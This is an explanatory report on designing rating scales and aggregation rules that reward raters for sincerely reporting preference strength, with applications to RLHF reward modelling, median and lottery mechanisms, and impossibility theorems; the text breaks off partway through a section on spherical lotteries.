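# Incentive-compatible rating scales for eliciting preference strength from raters

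## What do preference strength, sincerity and truncation mean on a rating scale?

People use a rating scale to put a number on how good something is. Critics give films stars, patients score their pain from 0 to 10, and companies that build language models pay people to grade the models' answers. Most scales are bounded, meaning they have a lowest and a highest value. A ranking of the options shows which one the rater likes best. Numbers could also show preference strength, which is how much more the rater likes one option than another. Whether they do depends partly on what the rater stands to gain. A scale, together with the rule that turns ratings into a result, is incentive-compatible if no other rating serves the rater better than a sincere one. The idea comes from economics and voting theory, and it matters for AI because ratings shape how language models behave.

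### From ratings to a reward model

Developers usually use ratings to change a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect judgments of its outputs and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an output is. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

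*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential version of the judging step that predates chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them. The researchers gave all the weight to the preferred clip, split it evenly for a tie, and left out the pairs that contractors couldn't compare. They therefore recorded a slight preference the same way as a strong one.

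When comparing language model outputs, a rater reads a prompt and two answers. The rater may itself be a language model (an AI rater). Many interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Lambert says that almost everyone reduces these ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer before training.

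To get from choices to scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

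The size of the reward gaps matters in the last step. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that in an idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards. With β = 1, a reward gap of 4.6 multiplies the odds of the better answer against the worse one by about 100, and a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by 1.01. A reward model that gets every ordering right but the gaps wrong will therefore make training strongly favour some answers that are only slightly better.

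### What a choice leaves out

The following example is adapted from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). Prompt 1 is a medical question with three possible answers. A certain rater values the accurate answer at 1, the vague one at 0.7 and the dangerous one at 0. Prompt 2 has two answers that are identical except for a spelling mistake in one.

Ordinal data give only the order of the options. They show that raters prefer the accurate medical answer to the dangerous one and the clean spelling to the slip, but not how strong each preference is. If language model A answers the medical question accurately but makes the spelling slip, and model B spells perfectly but gives the dangerous advice, each has one win and the two models tie.

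Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal labels can always pick the better of the models it could produce. Two developers might agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their labels would be identical, so any method must return the same model to both. If one developer prefers model A overall and the other prefers model B, the method has failed one of them.

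The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the gap between two answers from how often raters choose one over the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Nearly every rater will pick a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one, and an accurate medical answer over an inaccurate one. If both shares are 99%, the model assigns both pairs the same gap of 4.6. Real datasets also tend to have only one comparison per pair, so the frequency can't be observed.

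If raters' errors became rarer as the gap between two responses grew, in just the way the formula assumes, choice frequencies would show preference strength, and a reward model could pool evidence from similar prompts. But people misread and misclick at a rate that does not fall to zero however large the gap. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

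### Strength as a choice between gambles

So far the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 have no definition. If they were ordinal, any three numbers in the same order would serve equally well, so their averages would be meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options, one with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. An even chance within each pair gives averages of 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. RLHF maximises average reward, so it needs cardinal data, in which the sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

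Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to supply that meaning. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that chance is 75%, Bangkok's value lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Likewise, a value of 0.7 for the vague medical answer means that the rater is indifferent between getting it for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the accurate answer and a 30% chance of the dangerous one.

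This method determines where the middle option lies between the two ends, but the numbers assigned to the ends are arbitrary. The traveller's utilities can be 0, 0.75 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5. If u describes someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. So no option has an absolute utility, and two people's numbers can't be compared without a further assumption. Two raters may both report 1, 0.7 and 0 when one is horrified by the dangerous answer and the other is mildly annoyed. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's numbers by the standard deviation of those numbers before pooling them. This is a reasonable convention, but others would fit the choices between gambles equally well.

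A scale "from 0 to 1" therefore means little until someone says what 0 and 1 stand for. Feige and Tennenholtz, in *Responsive Lotteries*, use "unit range", which assigns 0 to the worst option on offer and 1 to the best. This does no harm for a single set of options, but it does over many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that ratings can be shifted by a different amount b for each prompt without changing a developer's preferences among models, but the scaling factor a must be the same for all prompts. Unit range applied prompt by prompt, however, scales each prompt's ratings by its own factor.

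Suppose the rater would accept at most a 1% risk of getting the dangerous answer instead of the accurate one on prompt 1 in order to remove the spelling slip on prompt 2. Then the slip lowers an answer's value by 0.01 on the scale of prompt 1. In the table, the best answer to each prompt has a value of 1, which the free shift allows.

| Answer | Utility, common scale | Unit range within each prompt | Common scale, rounded to five points |
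|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, accurate | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Prompt 1, vague | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Prompt 1, dangerous | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, clean | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Prompt 2, spelling slip | 0.99 | 0 | 5 |

Under unit range, the slip counts as much as the dangerous advice. The five-point version keeps the two prompts comparable but does not register the slip at all. It also distorts prompt 1, where the gaps of 0.3 and 0.7 become 1 and 3 points. A bounded scale with few steps cannot cover large differences and also distinguish small ones.

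All of this assumes that a rater's preferences are stable enough to measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires, among other things, that the rater can compare any two lotteries and has no circular preferences. Lambert thinks real raters meet essentially none of the theorem's conditions, because their preferences drift while they label, change with the framing, and can be circular when the outputs are complex. If so, a value of 0.7 is at best a rough summary of a rater's preferences.

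### Sincere reports and three grades of truthfulness

A sincere report matches the rater's real preferences as closely as the scale allows, so rounding does not make a report insincere. For prompt 1, the sincere report is (1, 0.7, 0) on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and (5, 4, 1) on the five-point scale.

Incentive compatibility doesn't guarantee honest ratings. Feige and Tennenholtz illustrate this with a rule that gives the rater the option with the highest rating. Under that rule, the rater on prompt 1 receives the accurate answer after reporting (1, 0.7, 0), (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 0.9), even though the last report places the dangerous answer far above the vague one. The rule is incentive-compatible because the rater never gains by lying. But anyone who reads the report learns only which option came first, because the rater can write anything below the top rating without changing the outcome.

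Eliciting preference strengths requires a strictly truthful rule, under which a rater does better with the sincere report than with any other (Feige and Tennenholtz call this "truthful dominant"). The definition treats reports that differ only by a shift and a positive rescaling as the same report. It excludes raters who find all the options equally good, since no choice of prize could motivate them.

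A rule is strategyproof if it is incentive-compatible whatever the other raters report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to RLHF. Because raters' choices are noisy, a rater counts as truthful in the paper if they draw each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by their real reward function. An RLHF method is strategyproof if, whatever labels the others give, no rater can get a final model that is better for them on average by labelling from a different reward function.

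Under a strategyproof rule, no rater can gain by lying. Majority vote between two answers is strategyproof, because voting for the answer a rater likes less can never help the one they prefer. Averaging numerical ratings is not, because a rater can exaggerate to pull the average towards their own view. A rule that ignores the ratings is also strategyproof, so strategyproofness, like plain incentive compatibility, doesn't guarantee that the ratings reveal much about raters' preferences.

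### Truncation and capping

Truncation can mean two things. In this report, it means that a rater stops early and leaves out a preference they hold. For example, a rater gives the accurate answer a 1 and leaves the vague and dangerous answers unrated, or gives both a 0, despite knowing that the vague answer is better than the dangerous one.

In the other case, the rater is willing to report their full preference strength, but the scale doesn't extend far enough. Suppose a team writes its instructions with ordinary chat in mind and defines 1 as an accurate answer and 0 as a vague one. On that scale the dangerous answer belongs at about −2.3, but the lowest score the form allows is 0, so the dangerous answer gets the same score as the vague one. Recording a strength beyond the end of the scale as the end value is called capping. It also happens on comparison scales, where a rater who has marked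 the accurate answer "much better" than the vague one has no stronger mark left for comparing the accurate answer with the dangerous one.

In both examples, the gap between the vague answer and the dangerous one is not recorded, but the causes need different fixes. Better incentives or less tiring work may persuade a rater to fill in missing ratings. If the form has no room for the strength of a rater's preference, incentives can't help, and the form needs different end points or a different kind of question.

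### Calibrated strengths and calibrated probabilities

"Calibrated" also has two uses. A weather forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A rater's statement that answer A is 99% likely to be the one people prefer can be checked in a similar way, by showing the pair to many people and counting how many prefer A.

Strengths are calibrated when reported gaps are proportional to real ones, so that a reported gap of 4 represents a preference twice as strong as a gap of 2. Because there is no event to count, calibration has to be tested with a further trade-off, such as whether the rater would give up one improvement of size 4 for two of size 2. Whitfill and Slocum point out that ordinary survey scales don't guarantee this proportionality, since a score of 1 out of 5 is not in any clear sense a fifth as good as a 5.

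A rater can be perfectly calibrated in one sense and fail completely in the other. In the running example, a rater who predicts a 99% preference for the accurate answer over the dangerous one, and a 99% preference for the clean spelling over the slip, may be exactly right both times, even though the strengths of the two preferences are 1 and 0.01 respectively.

### Three kinds of rater

Whether a report "serves the rater" depends on what the rater wants, and the theory deals with at least three different people.

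One kind of rater receives one of the options being rated. Feige and Tennenholtz imagine an airline passenger who rates a window, a middle and an aisle seat and then must sit in the seat the draw selects. A user who rates several draft answers and gets one of them to work with is in the same position. The prize itself is the incentive, so no payment is needed.

Another kind of rater receives none of the rated answers but cares about the finished model, which many other raters also influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider labellers of this kind, who misreport to strengthen a bias or narrative they favour.

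The third rater wants to finish the work and get paid. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, averaging three to five seconds per pair. In such work, a person with no interest in the result does best by clicking whatever is quickest. Fatigue can produce similar labels even when the rater isn't deliberately saving time, and Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns about fatigue in long annotation sessions.

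A rule that works for one of these kinds of rater can be useless for another. Giving raters the answer they rate highest gives the user a reason to name a true favourite, but gives the hurried contractor no reason to read the answers. An AI rater does not clearly belong to any of the three kinds. It does not use what it rates and earns no wage, and whether it has a stake in the resulting model depends on how its developers trained it.

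## Why does averaging ratings reward exaggeration, and which rules do not?

A rater who cares about a shared result has to consider what the other raters will report. Whether this tempts the rater to exaggerate depends on how the ratings are used. Sometimes they set a single number, such as a film's score on a website, and each rater wants that number to be close to their own. In other cases, raters score several options and the one with the highest total wins. Good truthful rules exist for setting a single number, but two theorems rule out most of what one would want from a rule for choosing among several options.

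### Five critics and one film

LeGrand and Cytron's *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity* takes its main example from Metacritic, a website that collects critics' ratings. Five critics rated the 1983 film *Videodrome* at 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose these ratings are sincere, meaning that each critic would most like the published rating to equal their own. The average is 0.716. The last critic wants 0.88 and can get closer to it by reporting 1, which raises the average to 0.74.

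The best reply takes one line of algebra. Suppose there are n raters, the other raters' reports add up to S, and a rater wants the average to be r. The rater needs a report v for which (v + S)/n = r, so

v = nr − S.

If v lies beyond one end of the scale, the rater does best by reporting that end. For the last critic, v = 5 × 0.88 − 2.7 = 1.7, so the best available report is 1.

The same formula can be written as v = r + (n − 1)(r − the others' average), so the rater should exaggerate by n − 1 times their disagreement with everyone else. The multiplier is 4 with five critics and 100 with 101 raters. With 101 raters, a disagreement of only 0.01 requires a shift as long as the whole scale. Each rater has less influence on the average in a larger group, so they must exaggerate more to move it by the same amount.

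The other critics can do this calculation too. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, traces their revisions. If all five start from sincere reports and revise at the same time, their reports become 0, 0.62, 1, 1 and 1. The average is then 0.724, so the second critic, who wants 0.7, drops to 0.5. The reports are now 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.7, and no critic can gain by changing a report.

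In every equilibrium under averaging, raters who want a higher result report the maximum, and raters who want a lower one report the minimum. Only a rater who already has exactly the result they want can report anything in between. LeGrand and Cytron prove that an equilibrium always exists and that every equilibrium gives the same average, even if individual reports differ.

Three of the five critics end up worse off than if everyone had been sincere, because they wanted 0.8 or more and the result fell from 0.716 to 0.7. The reports have also lost most of their information. A critic who wanted 0.8 and one who wanted 0.88 both report 1, so a reader can no longer tell their preferences apart.

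A longer scale doesn't solve the problem, because raters use the extra range to exaggerate more in opposite directions. If the critics may report anything from −99 to 100, the equilibrium reports are −99, −99, 2, 100 and 100, with an average of 0.8.

Dropping the most extreme ratings doesn't help much either. Figure skating drops the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest. This stops a single judge from moving the result with one wild score, but Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, show that it fails when several judges exaggerate together. In the film example, the critics could report 0, 0.1, 1, 1 and 1. Dropping the 0 and one of the 1s leaves an average of 0.7, as before. Louis and colleagues prove that under any trimming short of the median, all raters but at most one choose the ends of the scale. Their proof uses a demanding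 kind of equilibrium, in which no group of raters can gain by changing their reports together.

### Why the median removes the gain

The median is the middle rating when the ratings are in order, which for *Videodrome* is 0.8. If the critic who wants 0.7 reports a lower rating, the median stays at 0.8. If that critic reports a higher one, the median either stays the same or moves further above 0.7. The same argument in reverse applies to a critic who wants more than the median, and a critic whose own rating is the median already has the ideal result. The rule is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no critic can gain by reporting an insincere rating, whatever the others report.

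When the number of raters is even, the usual practice of averaging the two middle ratings again rewards exaggeration, because either of those two raters can shift the average. LeGrand avoids this by publishing whichever of the two ratings is nearer to 0.5, or 0.5 itself if it lies between them.

The argument assumes that raters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has one ideal result and, on either side of it, prefers results closer to it. Under that condition, *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes a family of strategyproof rules. The designer chooses n − 1 fixed points before seeing any of the n ratings, then publishes the median of all 2n − 1 numbers. The fixed points act like extra raters whose ratings never change. They affect where the median falls, but a real rater still can't move it closer to their ideal by exaggerating.

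The ordinary median belongs to this family. With five raters, its fixed points are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which cancel out. Putting all four points at 0 gives the lowest of the five ratings, and putting all four at 1 gives the highest. Moulin's rules are the only strategyproof ones that treat all raters alike and can produce any result on the scale, provided that raters may have any single-peaked preferences. If every rater minds a result that is too high exactly as much as one that is too low by the same amount, some other rules are strategyproof too. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that these other rules are medians with certain jumps, which let a designer exclude some results on the scale.

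### A rule that exaggerates on the raters' behalf

LeGrand and Cytron propose a member of Moulin's family that stays closer to the average. Raters report the result they want. A computer calculates the equilibrium ratings they would have reached by exaggerating against each other, and publishes the average of those ratings. For *Videodrome*, the critics report their sincere ratings, the computer finds equilibrium ratings of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the site publishes their average, 0.7.

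A critic can't gain by exaggerating, because the computer already exaggerates for them as far as is useful. LeGrand and Cytron link their rule to Moulin's work by showing that it amounts to adding evenly spaced fixed points to the critics' ratings and taking the middle number. For five raters, the fixed points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Together with the critics' ratings, this gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88. The middle number is 0.7, and it stays at 0.7 if the last critic reports 1.

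| Rule | *Videodrome*, sincere critics | *Videodrome*, strategic critics |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.716 | 0.7 |
| Average without highest and lowest | 0.767 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Computed equilibrium, scale 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The evenly spaced points also protect minorities better than the ordinary median does. If three raters report 0 and two report 1, the median is 0 and the two have no influence, which LeGrand and Cytron call majority tyranny. Their rule gives 0.4, the same as the average.

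The computer can also simulate raters with a longer scale than the real one, which spreads out the fixed points and gives a different strategyproof rule. To find the rule closest to averaging, LeGrand and Cytron used Metacritic's ratings of 4,581 films, each rated by at least three critics. The closest rule used a simulated scale from about −0.84 to 1.90. Its results typically differed from the average by 0.032 (root-mean-square), or about three points on a scale of 100.

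That is a small difference to accept for removing the incentive to exaggerate, but it is an average over many films, with more weight on films that have many ratings. For *Videodrome*, the fitted rule gives 0.8, while the average is 0.716. The test also depends on the critics' published ratings being sincere. LeGrand and Cytron had no large set of ratings from a strategyproof system, so they could only hope that critics care more about their reputations than about moving a film's score.

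### What the median throws away

To keep ratings truthful, the median and the computed equilibrium must ignore how far a rating lies from the result and use only whether it is above or below. If the harshest critic lowers their rating of *Videodrome* from 0.4 to 0.1, the average falls from 0.716 to 0.656, but the median stays at 0.8 and the computed equilibrium stays at 0.7.

This insensitivity makes the rules strategyproof. If reports further from the result pulled it further, raters would have a reason to exaggerate. The same insensitivity gives raters only a weak reason to be sincere. Under the computed-equilibrium rule, the result is 0.7 whether the last critic reports 0.7, 0.88 or 1. The rule is incentive-compatible but not strictly truthful, so a careless or mischievous rater can report a false number without getting a worse result. Making the sincere report strictly better requires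 an additional mechanism, such as a lottery over the options.

In this theory, a sincere report is the result the rater wants, which may differ from the quality the rater sees. A critic who thinks *Videodrome* deserves 0.88 but hopes to sell as many tickets as possible will want the published rating to be 1. Reporting 1 is then sincere, and no choice of fixed points will get the critic to report 0.88. The report also doesn't show how much the critic would mind a result of 0.7 compared with 0.8.

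Exaggeration is harder to prevent when raters score several things at once. If they score a film's acting and script separately, and the result they want for one doesn't depend on the other, the designer can take a separate median for each. LeGrand and Cytron point out that without that independence, a 1991 theorem by Lin Zhou rules out any generally strategyproof method except letting one person decide.

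The difficulty is easiest to see when the numbers must add up to a fixed total. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, consider people who divide 100 units among three projects. The medians for the three projects need not add up to 100, so they have to be rescaled, which makes manipulation possible again. In one example, a participant wants the split (20, 20, 60), but sincere reports by all five people give (12.5, 12.5, 75). This participant can get exactly the split they want by reporting (35, 35, 30).

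For AI training, the median is still an attractive starting point, and Kleine Buening and colleagues build their strategyproof RLHF method on it.

### Scoring several options so that one wins

In score voting, raters score several options on the same scale and the option with the highest total wins. The simplest version is approval voting, where the only scores are 0 and 1. A scale from 0 to 100 seems to let raters express much more.

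Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, prove that in large electorates, a longer scale than approval voting's two levels makes no strategic difference. Every equilibrium under score voting has a counterpart under approval voting, and vice versa, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about which options might tie.

The reason is that a ballot matters only if it breaks a tie for first place. Call the three medical answers from the earlier example A (accurate), V (vague) and D (dangerous), with values of 1, 0.7 and 0 to the rater. Let p(A,V) be the chance that A and V are close enough for one extra point to decide between them. In a large electorate, one ballot hardly changes these chances. Each point given to V is then worth

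0.7 × p(V,D) − 0.3 × p(A,V).

The first term is the gain from V beating D, and the second is the loss from V beating A. If the total is positive, each extra point for V helps, so the rater should give V the maximum. If it is negative, each extra point hurts, so the rater should give V zero. The total is zero when a tie between A and V is 7/3 times as likely as one between V and D. A score of 0.7 is never better than both the maximum and zero.

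The value 0.7 does affect the answer, since a rater who values V at 0.9 would switch to zero only when a tie between A and V is nine times as likely as one between V and D. But the ballot shows only a 0 or a 1, which depends on both the rater's preference and their guess about how others will vote, and a reader can't separate the two.

Núñez and Laslier find that strategic raters also exaggerate when they have a fixed number of points to spread over the options, as in surveys that ask people to divide 100 points. These raters put all their points on one option, so the system has the same equilibria as an election where everyone has one vote.

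In small groups a middle score can be the best reply. In one of Núñez and Laslier's examples, seven voters score three options 0, 1 or 2, and two of the voters value the options at 0, 6 and 1. These two should give 2 points to the option worth 6 and none to the option worth 0. With the other ballots as in the example and ties broken by lot, giving the third option 0 or 2 yields an expected value of 1, while giving it 1 yields 1.11 because more options stay tied for first place. But the sincere score for an option worth 1 out of 6 is a third of a point, which rounds to 0, so the middle score isn't sincere.

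Exaggeration under approval voting still loosely preserves the order of a voter's preferences. LeGrand calls a ballot weakly sincere if it never scores a worse option above a better one, although it may score them equally. For example, a voter who values three options at 1, 0.8 and 0 and approves the first two is weakly sincere. LeGrand notes that a voter who knows how everyone else will vote always has a weakly sincere ballot that does at least as well as any other, so this voter may hide a preference but never needs to reverse one.

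### Two impossibility theorems

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem that limits how much a different rule for turning scores into a winner can help. If at least three options can win, raters may rank them in any order, and the rule uses no chance, then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed rater's favourite always wins. Gibbard's version covers every kind of ballot, including scores. It shows that unless there is a dictator, some rater will sometimes need to know the other ballots to choose their own best ballot.

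LeGrand gives a simple example of an election in which each voter casts one vote. A voter prefers A to B and B to C, and the other votes are 40 for A, 50 for B and 50 for C. A vote for A would leave B and C tied, so the voter does best by voting for B.

The theorem depends on each of its conditions. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. If preferences are single-peaked, some rankings are ruled out, and Moulin's median rules are strategyproof. If chance is allowed, the organisers can draw one ballot at random and choose its top option. Nobody then has a reason to name a false favourite, but the rule ignores strength of preference, and a single eccentric ballot can decide the result.

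Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker standard than strategyproofness. It requires only that sincerity is best on average, given what a rater believes about the others and assuming that they are sincere. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, show that no rule that makes full use of preference strength can meet even this standard.

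Kikuchi and Koriyama consider a setting with at least two raters, at least two options and no money changing hands. Each rater privately knows a value between 0 and 1 for each option. Any combination of values must be possible, and the values must vary continuously, but raters' preferences may be correlated in any way. A rule is efficient if no other rule would give one rater more on average without giving another less. In this setting, the only efficient rules that are Bayesian incentive-compatible are dictatorships.

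In their proof, Kikuchi and Koriyama first show that an efficient rule must add up the raters' values, possibly with different weights, and choose the option with the highest total. Unless one rater has all the weight, some rater has a positive weight of at most half. That rater never loses by reporting 1 for their favorite option and 0 for their least favorite, and doing so sometimes changes the result in their favor, so sincere reporting is not their best policy.

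Two raters each value option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.5, while a third values A at 0 and B at 0.9. The totals are 1.2 for A and 1.9 for B, so B should win. But if the first two raters report 1 for A and 0 for B, A wins. Majority voting would remove their reason to exaggerate, and it would still choose A because it gives their slight preference for A the same weight as the third rater's strong preference for B.

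The proof works by stretching a rater's best and worst values to the ends of the scale, so it doesn't apply to raters whose values already run from 0 to 1. Those raters can still exaggerate their ratings of the options in between. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl, who had earlier reached the same conclusion for two people with opposite rankings of three options and different views of the middle one.

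The theorem prevents a truthful rule from using all the information about preference strength, but such a rule can still use some of it. Kikuchi and Koriyama also cite work by Semin Kim, who found that a Bayesian incentive-compatible rule can achieve a higher total value this way than any rule based on rankings alone.

Another approach is to link many decisions together. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that, over many independent copies of the same problem, a suitable mechanism can come close to any efficient rule. It gives each rater a budget of reports that matches how often each preference is expected to occur. A rater who may answer "much better" on only a tenth of the prompts has to save that answer for the cases that matter most. The organiser must know roughly how often strong preferences occur, and a rater who receives unusually important prompts will run out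 of strong reports.

### How much do people exaggerate?

The theory assumes that people calculate perfectly. Louis and colleagues tested how 135 students at the University of Cyprus voted in groups of five. Each student had an ideal number between 1 and 100 and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. The groups played about 80 rounds under one of three rules: the average, the average without the highest and lowest votes, or the median. Students could see everyone's ideal number and watch the votes change for at least 20 seconds before a round closed.

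Under both averaging rules, most votes were at one end of the scale. The average rule produced results 4.6 points from the strategic prediction and 8.5 points from the sincere prediction, which assumes people vote for their ideal numbers. Louis and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two predictions to the results of both averaging rules, and the strategic prediction received 77% of the weight. Under the median, votes were much closer to people's ideal numbers, and the results were 2.3 points from the sincere prediction.

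Dropping the extreme votes made little difference to how much people exaggerated, but it moved the results further from the centre of the scale, to 20 points away on average, compared with 16 under plain averaging. An organiser who trims ratings to get a more moderate result may get a more extreme one.

Puppe and Rollmann gave participants a harder task. In groups of five, 120 people divided a budget among three projects, using either the average or rescaled medians. None of the 288 results under the average matched the result of sincere voting, compared with 39 of 288 (13.5%) under the medians. The share under the medians was 24% when people knew each other's preferences and 7% when they didn't. These figures understate individual honesty, since one insincere report can change a group's result.

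Even so, many participants under the medians chose a report that was as good for them as any other but was rarely the sincere one, even though insincerity gained them nothing. In the cases where someone could have gained by misreporting, like the participant who wanted (20, 20, 60), nobody found the misreport that would have helped. When a rule is only weakly truthful, several reports can serve a rater equally well, and researchers can't count on getting the sincere one.

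Both experiments paid people according to the result and had them play repeatedly, which encourages strategy. Real voters seem to behave differently. Núñez and Laslier discuss experiments that compared approval voting with longer scales. Voters did not concentrate on the extreme grades, yet the different scales tended to produce the same winner.

One possible reason is that a sincere ballot often works nearly as well as a strategic one, so working out a better ballot is hardly worth the effort for most raters. Suppose, in Núñez and Laslier's model, that the rater of the medical answers thinks all ties are equally likely. The best ballot then gives the accurate and vague answers 1 and the dangerous answer 0. The sincere ballot of 1, 0.7 and 0 achieves 93% of the best ballot's expected benefit. With three options and equally likely ties, that share never falls below about 92%, whatever the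 value of the middle option.

Raters have less reason to be sincere when they know which options are in contention. If the only likely tie is between the accurate answer and the vague one, the sincere ballot separates them by 0.3 and has only 30% of the effect of the strategic ballot, which separates them by 1. A rater who can see the running totals therefore has good reason to exaggerate.

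## Can a single rater be rewarded for reporting exact strengths?

In theory, a single rater can be rewarded for reporting exact strengths, but the reward has to be one of the rated options, and the ratings have to change the rater's chances of getting each one. Feige and Tennenholtz call such a draw, which involves one rater and no money, a responsive lottery. Under their rules, a rater who wants the best prize on average does strictly better by reporting truthfully. The rater has no reason to exaggerate to outvote others, as raters do when ratings are averaged, because there are no other raters.

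### The quadratic lottery

Suppose a rater gives the worst of three options 0, the best 1 and the middle one x. Feige and Tennenholtz's quadratic rule then draws the prize with these chances:

| Option | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Worst | (1 − x)²/6 |
| Middle | (1 + 2x)/6 |
| Best | (4 − x²)/6 |

The chances always add up to 1. A higher x makes the middle option more likely and the other two less likely.

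Let u be the middle option's true value to the rater. The worst option is worth 0 and adds nothing, so the average value of the prize is

V(x) = (4 − x²)/6 + u(1 + 2x)/6 = (4 + u + 2ux − x²)/6.

The slope of V is (u − x)/3, which is positive when x is below u and negative when x is above u, so x = u is the only best report. Subtracting V(x) from V(u) shows that reporting x instead of u lowers V by (x − u)²/6.

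For the rater of the medical answers, who values the vague answer at 0.7, the rule works out as follows.

| Report for the vague answer | Accurate | Vague | Dangerous | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.783 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 33.3% | 4.2% | 0.858 |
| 0.7 | 58.5% | 40.0% | 1.5% | 0.865 |
| 0.9 | 53.2% | 46.7% | 0.2% | 0.858 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.850 |

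Pushing the vague answer down to 0, the exaggeration that score voting often rewards, costs this rater about 0.08.

When the rater raises x slightly, the middle option gains some chance of winning. A share x of that gain comes from the best option and a share 1 − x from the worst, so the rater is in effect trading a gamble that gives the best option with probability x, and the worst otherwise, for the middle option. The rater benefits from this trade as long as x is below u. The traveller made the same comparison between Bangkok and a gamble on Cardiff or Amsterdam, but here one number settles the comparison for every possible gamble.

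The rater also has to say which option is best and which is worst. The rater can't gain by lying about the order, because a higher-rated option never has a smaller chance of winning than a lower-rated one.

Other formulas work too, provided that as the reported value x rises, the best option's chance falls x times as fast as the middle option's chance rises. Feige and Tennenholtz also give a cubic rule, with chances of (1 − 3x² + 2x³)/8, (1 + 3x²)/8 and (6 − 2x³)/8 for the worst, middle and best options. A small error lowers the rater's expected utility about 1.6 times as much under the cubic rule as under the quadratic one when the true value is 0.7, but less than half as much when it is 0.2. A designer who mainly wants fine distinctions among good answers might therefore prefer the cubic rule.

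### How strong is the incentive?

The cost of a misreport grows with the square of the error, so small errors cost very little. Suppose getting the accurate answer instead of the dangerous one is worth $10 to the rater. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who values the vague answer at 0.7 loses on average less than 2 cents by reporting 0.6 or 0.8, 15 cents by reporting 1, and 82 cents by reporting 0. The rule gives the rater a good reason not to truncate, but hardly any reason to spend another minute deciding whether the vague answer deserves 0.6 or 0.7.

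The lottery also wastes value, since a sincere report earns the rater only 0.865, while taking the accurate answer directly would earn 1. Feige and Tennenholtz point out that the organiser can give the rater the top-rated option most of the time and run the lottery only occasionally. If the lottery runs a tenth of the time, the average value rises to 0.987 and the rule is still strictly truthful. But the loss from every misreport also falls to a tenth, so the 2-cent loss becomes 0.2 cents.

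### More options, and why the lotteries lie on a sphere

For more than three options, Feige and Tennenholtz's spherical rule can be explained geometrically. With three options, each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner is one option for certain and the centre is an equal chance of all three. A rater's preferences point in the direction across this triangle in which the average value of the prize rises fastest. Adding a constant to all the ratings, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves this direction unchanged.

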